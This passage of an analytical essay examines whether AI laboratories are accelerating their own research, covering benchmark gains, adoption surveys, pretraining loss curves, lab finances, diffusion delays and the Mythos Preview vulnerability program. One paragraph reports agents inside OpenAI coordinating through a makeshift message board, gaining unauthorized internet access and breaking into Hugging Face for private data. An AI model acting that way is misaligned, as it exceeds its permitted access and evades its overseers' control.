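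Anthropic has measured large gains on a well-specified engineering task, in which Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks for correctness. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The improvement between models is enormous, but the task has only one number to improve, so it doesn't show that Claude became seventeen times better at research.

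Anthropic also has evidence of progress on vaguer problems. In its most open-ended category of coding sessions, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model graded the sessions, and people still chose the problems. But the increase is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that progress extends beyond tasks that can be scored automatically. It is weaker evidence about the kind of open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

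The benchmarks are another source of doubt. METR notes that models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks Anthropic uses, so fewer tests can tell a good model from a better one. The slope then depends heavily on a few difficult benchmarks and on whether they resemble the work that matters. Kinniment and colleagues similarly concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

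Even if AI speeds up only well-specified tasks, it could strengthen the feedback loop. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI starts making such contributions, it would speed up the steps that the next model most depends on.

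## Why economic statistics cannot see progress inside laboratories

People who argue that AI is spreading slowly usually cite surveys of how many businesses use it, estimates of how many hours people spend on it, or national productivity figures. These are good evidence about the economy as a whole, but almost no evidence about whether a laboratory has sped up its own research.

### What the usual figures measure

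The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The survey asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025.

In November 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function. The measured share rose at once to 17.3%. It reached 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau has since reworded the question again. Large companies use AI more, and the average share among those with at least 250 employees was 40.7%.

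A firm may answer yes in this survey only because one employee asked a chatbot to draft a letter, so hours of use are more informative. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

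The Census Bureau found similarly small effects on jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

The broadest figure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every quarter for nonfarm businesses. Many things besides AI affect it, including recessions and changes in which industries are growing, so even a large effect of AI could take years to identify.

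### One laboratory in a workforce of 160 million

Suppose a laboratory employs 5,000 people in a national workforce of 160 million. Its share of the workforce is

5,000 ÷ 160,000,000 ≈ 0.003%.

If an AI laboratory employs about 0.003% of American workers, and its staff each produce as much as the average worker, doubling their output raises national output by about 0.003%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports productivity growth to one decimal place, so this gain is about a thirtieth of the smallest change it publishes. Even if each employee's work were worth twenty times the average, the gain would be about 0.06%, which is still too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

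Economic statistics might not show progress inside a laboratory because national accounts mostly value the research a company does for itself by what it costs. If a laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same staff and processors, its costs don't change, so its measured output hardly changes. Buying more processors would raise measured investment whether or not the research had become more productive.

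The Census survey has a different problem, because it counts any business that uses AI, however little. A frontier laboratory could have answered yes in 2023, when its engineers were copying code from a chatbot, and again in 2026, when agents were writing most of the code.

An unreleased model also has no sales. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Other businesses could not use these internal models, so they could not affect the adoption figures. If Anthropic releases one, customers will still have to decide what to use it for and change how they work before it can raise their productivity.

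### What slow adoption is evidence for

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that economic statistics measure the right thing, because their thesis is about AI's effects on society. If a laboratory doubled the speed of its research but nothing changed outside it, that would be evidence of AI's capabilities but not of large effects on society.

The reply is right about the present economy. The surveys show that AI had changed little at most businesses by early 2026, whatever the laboratories could do. They are also weak evidence that the models on sale at the time were limited. If those models could have done most office work cheaply and reliably, executives would probably have used them for more than 1.5 hours a week.

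But low adoption is not evidence that the best existing model is only slightly better than the released ones, or that AI research is not accelerating. The Census Bureau would have found adoption of about 24.6% whether or not one laboratory's research had doubled in speed by September 2026.

Rising adoption is equally poor evidence of rising capability. The jump in November 2025 came from a change in wording, and the later increase could have come partly from lower prices or more convenient products.

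Past adoption is also an uncertain guide to future effects. It shows how quickly businesses took up the models that AI companies offered them, but far more capable models might overcome obstacles that those models did not.

AI can also have effects without businesses adopting it. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving roughly 1,200 agents inside OpenAI that were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. No survey of business use would record this as an effect of AI. So even as evidence about AI's effects, low adoption is reassuring only about those that depend on businesses choosing to use AI.

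### Indicators that could detect internal gains

Benchmarks can reveal a better model long before productivity statistics do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, and reasoning models improved on them about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But outsiders can run such tests only on models they can use, so they cannot detect gains that stay inside a laboratory.

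*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, many of which only the laboratories can collect. Some, such as lists of what AI systems may do without approval and records of attempts to sabotage experiments, track how well people oversee those systems. The table covers five that could reveal faster or more automated research, and other reasons each might change.

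| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on coding and more on checking AI's work | Managers have reassigned staff |
| Number of researchers | The laboratory needs fewer people | Layoffs or departures to competitors |
| How the laboratory divides its computing power | More of it runs AI systems for internal use | New models need more computing power for each task |
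| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs or more expensive chips |
| Computing power needed to reach a given test score | It falls faster than before | People have found a better method |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is a perfect guide and recommend using several together. For example, suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing power, then raises its spending on computing power to $9 billion. Computing power's share of the total rises from 80% to 90%, but the extra money could simply pay for a larger training run. Automation becomes a much more likely explanation if the extra processors run AI researchers, the human researchers spend less time coding, and each model needs less computing power than expected.

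Anthropic's measurements of its own work and METR's assessment of the company are early examples of this approach. Outsiders can also use public sources to estimate how many researchers there are and how computing power is divided. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues don't define a level at which automation becomes excessive, so the metrics could show a change but not whether it was dangerous.

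### What pretraining loss measures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that laboratories usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's *pretraining loss* for successive models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his company's curve.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before:

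loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 25%, the loss is about 1.39, which is worse because a lower loss means better prediction.

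Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that model.

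That change may matter more than its size suggests, because the tokens that remain hard to predict may be the ones that require the most understanding. A model predicting the last line of a mathematical proof, for example, does better if it can follow the argument. Pachocki regards most other techniques in AI as ways of using the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the models' loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is direct evidence of a change inside OpenAI that business surveys could not have detected.

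In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Even moderate progress would look fast beside that, so a sevenfold increase in pace doesn't mean that the models were becoming more capable seven times as fast. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small.

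### What the loss curves leave out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he also lists three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes.

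His first objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's loss curve from 2023 to 2025 does not show most of the company's progress in that period. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

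The second drawback is that a laboratory can change the number by altering how it trains or tests a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, it never produces a Z and its loss on any text containing one is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this change but might miss a subtler one.

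Kaplan's remaining objection applies to using loss as a limit, because laboratories that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which might produce more dangerous models. The objection is no reason to stop publishing loss curves, which are also less likely to be manipulated when nothing depends on them.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The word's probability is again 1/4, but the average loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026) makes this point in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* and notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than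 OpenAI. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

Pachocki himself points out another difficulty, that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the loss that better models could remove if the minimum is 0.6, but only about a quarter if the minimum is 0.3.

Loss curves also don't show why a model improved. A laboratory can lower its loss with more computing power, better data or better algorithms, and either people or AI systems may have found the improvements. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's results plotted against the computing power used for training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, less than people often assume. That suggests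 much of the improvement in those models came from better software. Publishing the computing power used for every point on the curve would help to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs, but only records of how researchers made the improvements could show how much AI contributed.

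## Whether laboratories need customers to keep advancing

A laboratory can speed up its research without any change in its customers' offices, but it still has to pay for its processors. This gives defenders of the normal-technology view another reply to the objection from self-improvement. They can argue that diffusion still governs the feedback loop, through the laboratory's budget:

1. AI research needs computing power, for experiments and for running AI researchers.
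2. Computing power costs money.
3. The money comes from customers, or from investors who expect customers later.
4. Customers spend more only as they find more uses for AI, which is diffusion.

Laboratories almost certainly need computing power to keep advancing. In the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic says that developing frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

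Revenue is less closely tied to diffusion, because a laboratory needs large sales but not sales to every part of the economy. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). Yet most firms surveyed in early 2026 said AI had changed little. A few industries that adopt quickly can therefore pay for a lot of research. Software alone, at about 2% of US output, is worth roughly $600 billion a year.

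### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate, was about $50 billion at the end of September. Fortune reported in December that the figure had hardly changed by the end of November, though OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

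Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the same quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 15%. Part of its lead over OpenAI comes from accounting. Dina explains that Anthropic counts what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI excludes its partners' share of some sales.

Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, which makes the company look far weaker than it is. Of that loss, $80 billion came in the first six months, and Tully attributes most of it to a non-cash change in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. The business generated about $3.45 billion in cash over those six months, after capital spending.

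Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing power than it now uses. Totals differ because reporters count different contracts. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully counts $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%). The payments are spread over many years, but some large ones are due soon. Deals with SpaceX alone give Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029.

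Most of Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic itself has. Many can use less or leave with little notice, and by June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

### When the bill outgrows the revenue

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computing power and earns $20 billion, about the same ratio as Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026. If its computing bill triples every year while its revenue doubles, after three years it will be spending $270 billion a year on computing power and earning $160 billion.

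| Year | Compute bill ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| 3 | 270 | 160 | −110 |
| 4 | 810 | 320 | −490 |

The laboratory has to raise the missing money from outside or let its computing power grow more slowly. A reserve of $200 billion would cover the shortfalls in years 2 and 3 but not the one in year 4. A reserve ten times as large would last only one year longer, because the shortfall in year 5 would be $1,790 billion. Salaries and other costs, which the example leaves out, would make the money run out sooner.

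Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fits the example exactly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year, slightly faster than its spending on computing power is growing.

OpenAI's revenue and compute bill have both been roughly tripling each year. If revenue and all costs keep tripling, the loss will triple too, so a quarterly loss of $10.9 billion would become about $33 billion a year later and $98 billion the year after that. OpenAI can avoid this only by earning more per dollar of cost, as it did between the second and third quarters, when its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%.

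### Money from investors, technology groups and states

Investors have been willing to fund gaps of this size. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its IPO had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. That comes to $93.5 billion before fees, on top of the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments listed in its prospectus.

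These investors may be paying for the prospect of AI that improves itself, rather than for ordinary sales growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the company's core business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe in that plan could fund years of research to get later models, even if customers are slow to adopt the current ones.

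Investors can lose confidence much faster than customers change their habits. In October, OpenAI gave an annualized revenue figure $20 billion below the one it had given investors a month earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that this fuelled talk of a bubble, although Axios reported that the higher figure had simply counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. A laboratory that depends on outside money might have to cut its research suddenly, even while its sales are rising.

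Large technology companies are less exposed to this risk. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from advertising income, and a government could pay from taxes. If independent laboratories ran short of money, the research might move to richer owners instead of stopping. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own need for processors ahead of Anthropic's.

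Chip production limits how much computing power any of these funders can buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarizes AI news, calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would double in under three years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than the world's stock.

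Extra money would then mostly raise prices. There were signs of this in spring 2026. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the price of computing power had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Outside capital can replace revenue for a while, but it does much less to relieve a shortage of hardware.

### A loop on existing hardware

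A software intelligence explosion would avoid this shortage, because it needs no additional processors and its compute bill wouldn't have to grow. The 17-month calculation described earlier, in which software progress becomes ten times as fast, gives a rough cost. According to Clawdbytes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Seventeen months at that rate would cost about $71 billion, well below the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter, so 17 months would cost about $32 billion, roughly a quarter of the cash in its prospectus. If the loop worked that quickly, neither company would need new customers to pay for the processors.

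OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out, so they have to keep paying for it. People who make this argument sometimes speak instead of hardware that a laboratory has already bought. The loop itself could also raise rents. Todd reasons that the price of computing power should approach the value of the AI workers it can run. An H100 processor rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and he thinks the price could rise towards a typical white-collar wage of $50 an hour if AI could do any remote job. A laboratory with long contracts at fixed prices would be protected, but one that had to renew its contracts could face a bill 25 times as large.

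The bigger uncertainty is whether research can keep accelerating without more processors. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point. If AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments, a laboratory can pay for the whole acceleration from its reserves. If they need experiments near the size of the best models, the laboratory needs more processors for each generation, and its costs start growing again. The revenue argument is therefore only as strong as the case that computing power is a bottleneck.

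### Selling access or doing research

A processor that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing power for serving customers, so about 60% of the total went to research and development.

That share appears to have risen since. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The figures for the two periods come from different sources, so a small difference between them means little, but the company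 was clearly not depriving research of computing power to serve customers.

It managed this because each processor that served customers brought in much more money. Kahn reports that revenue rose 14-fold from the first half of 2025, while the cost of serving customers rose by only 135%, to $2.4 billion. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $1.10 in the first half of 2025 and nearly $7 a year later.

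At that rate, selling access is a good way to pay for research. If Anthropic moved $1 billion worth of processors from customers to research, it would give up as much as $7 billion in revenue, which could rent several times as many processors later. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company would drop its least valuable customers first and because cloud partners and staff take part of the revenue. Even so, the move would make sense only in unusual circumstances, such as a shortage so severe that money can't buy more processors, or a race in which research done now is worth several times as much as research done next year. A laboratory might believe it was in such a race if it were close to full automation with a rival just behind.

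The laboratory might not be able to move all those processors anyway. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the ones that cloud partners use to sell its models.

Withholding the best model is a separate decision, since a laboratory can use its newest model for research while it sells an older one. The cost depends on how long it waits to release the newest model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. Some customers would presumably stay with an older model, but many could switch if a competitor released a better one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's.

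Delaying a release by a few months costs much less, and the laboratory's own researchers get to use the model before competitors can study it. A laboratory has the most reason to withhold a model when it is expensive to run, its main advantage is in AI research, and the laboratory's older models still sell well. The laboratory can also use the model to train a cheaper one and sell that. Customers then pay for the feedback loop without using the best system it produces, so strong sales don't guarantee that people outside the laboratory have had time to adapt to the latest capabilities.

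### Accelerator now, limit later

So far, revenue has done more to speed up the loop than to slow it down. Todd describes a flywheel in which better models bring in more money, which pays for more computing power. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. At Anthropic, each dollar spent on computing power brought in about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

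A lack of revenue would constrain OpenAI only after a delay, because investors are covering the gap between its revenue and its spending for now. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and both companies have probably raised enough money to keep going until then. The limits on judgment and experiments are therefore better reasons to doubt that forecast than a shortage of customers.

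It becomes a much better reason if automating research takes longer. Anthropic was spending about $22 billion a year on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $1.4 trillion a year by mid-2029, more than twice the current output of the entire US software industry. To cover that from sales, Anthropic would need customers far beyond the industries that have adopted AI quickly, including many of the slow ones that Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on.

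## What happens when a large capability gain is released at once

A laboratory that automates its own research could make several years' worth of progress before its customers see any of it. If it then releases the result, everyone else has to adjust to all of that progress at once. The delay between invention and use could shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on what people have to do before they can use the new model.

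Before people can benefit from a newly released model, they need access to it. They also have to learn what it does well and when to distrust it, and somebody has to build it into products for particular jobs. Organizations may have to rearrange their work around those products, and in some fields a regulator has to approve them. A more capable model could shorten some of these delays much more than others.

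| Source of delay | How a more capable model could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hardly at all, since developers can already reach millions of users at once | Restrictions on who may use it, and shortages of computing power |
| Learning | It understands vague instructions and teaches its users | Finding out which mistakes it makes |
| Building products | It writes the software | Getting an organization's private data and unwritten knowledge |
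| Reorganizing work | It plans the change, or takes over whole jobs | Agreement among managers, staff and other firms |
| Legal approval | It prepares applications and analyses evidence | Tests on people, and decisions by regulators and courts |

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organizations leave much of what they know unwritten, and that privacy rules may stop them from sharing the rest. Developers may therefore have to improve their products separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Institutions are even harder to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

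### Five steps in order, or straight to the fifth

Suppose AI normally improves by one step a year, and society takes a year to absorb each step. A laboratory then makes five steps quickly and releases them together. If people have to absorb the steps in order, they won't make full use of the fifth until five years after the release, so the delay for that step grows from one year to five. Without the acceleration, the fifth step would have arrived four years later and taken one year to absorb, so people would have reached full use on the same date.

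The delay is much shorter if the newest model makes the earlier adjustments unnecessary or carries them out itself. If q is the share of each earlier adjustment that people still have to make, full use takes

T = 1 + 4q

years from release. That is one year if q is 0, two years if q is 1/4, and five years if q is 1.

One reason to expect a high q is that earlier steps can train people for later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who got the internet at home in the 1990s had often practised at work or at a friend's house, and kept learning as connections got cheaper and more websites appeared. A sudden release gives people no such practice, but it does let them skip adjustments that are needed only because the older technology is hard to use.

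### Access and integration

Alexander gives an example of such a skip in his reply for the AI Futures Project. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted AI to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had to buy a specialized tool, connect it to its computer systems and train its doctors. Doctors could use chatbots without any of these steps. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this mostly happened without their institutions' involvement. Another study found that AI use among lawyers rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

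He attributes this speed to AI being so general and so similar to people that a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. He therefore expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI is adopted, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious ones. He also doubts that hours of use measure importance well, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

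Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most doctors in a survey by the American Medical Association used AI, but that included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 76%, so the surveys probably used different questions or sampled different doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use a new feature.

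Alexander is right that AI can start to matter before the most cautious hospital adopts it. But the boldest users can set the pace only where they can act alone. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without anyone's permission, but one doctor can't approve a new drug, and one enthusiastic controller can't modernize air traffic control.

Where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the model to keep adoption slow. The health-software company Epic made a sepsis tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do only after suspecting an infection. A more capable model might not depend on such a clue, but a hospital would still have to test it on real patients, since Epic's tool had also looked accurate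 beforehand.

Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily reorganize a profession either. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Many of those models do one narrow task, so the example is weaker evidence about a model that could do a radiologist's whole job.

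### Mythos Preview and the nine-week head start

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent case of a sudden gain in one ability, breaking into software. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, it said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers got a similar model.

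Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on how large the gain was. It distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an *exploit*, which uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* similarly describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

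Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws made public at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, so the organizations may have found more simply because they searched more. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly reduced the human work of sorting real flaws from false alarms.

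Mythos Preview delivered perhaps seven months of progress at once, mostly in one skill, so it is a much milder test than five years of progress in everything would be.

The defenders' head start lasted nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards against hacking. A US government order then suspended access until July 1. A week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that the company still lacked strong enough safeguards. It also extended the program to about 150 more organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, so these new members had a head start of a week at most.

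Companies with their own security teams used the time well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. By June, many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches.

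Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, though many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds to 680 projects and knew that 629 of those flaws, or about 12%, had been patched.

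VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the comparison. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have published a fix. Dividing by 37,966 is also misleading, since Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone. And outsiders can't see the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Even by the higher count, maintainers hadn't patched most of the open-source flaws they knew about.

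Faster discovery of flaws can lengthen the delay in fixing them. Suppose the volunteers on a project can handle 10 reports a month and usually receive 8. If they start receiving 80 because of AI, the backlog grows by 70 a month, and each new report waits longer than the last. AI can write patches too, but people still have to check whether each flaw is real. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanner had produced for curl and found that the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all minor.

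Volunteers also get tired. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped its security work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says that unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript software and that the foundation wanted to show them it was fine to take a break. The foundation still published a record number of flaws in September, although it worked for only half the month.

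Attackers don't have to wait for maintainers, and a single unpatched flaw may be enough for them. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that businesses are slow to adopt AI, but a similar delay is dangerous when defenders have to respond to it. So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits the company with finding. But that count leaves out any flaws that attackers found for themselves with AI.

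### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

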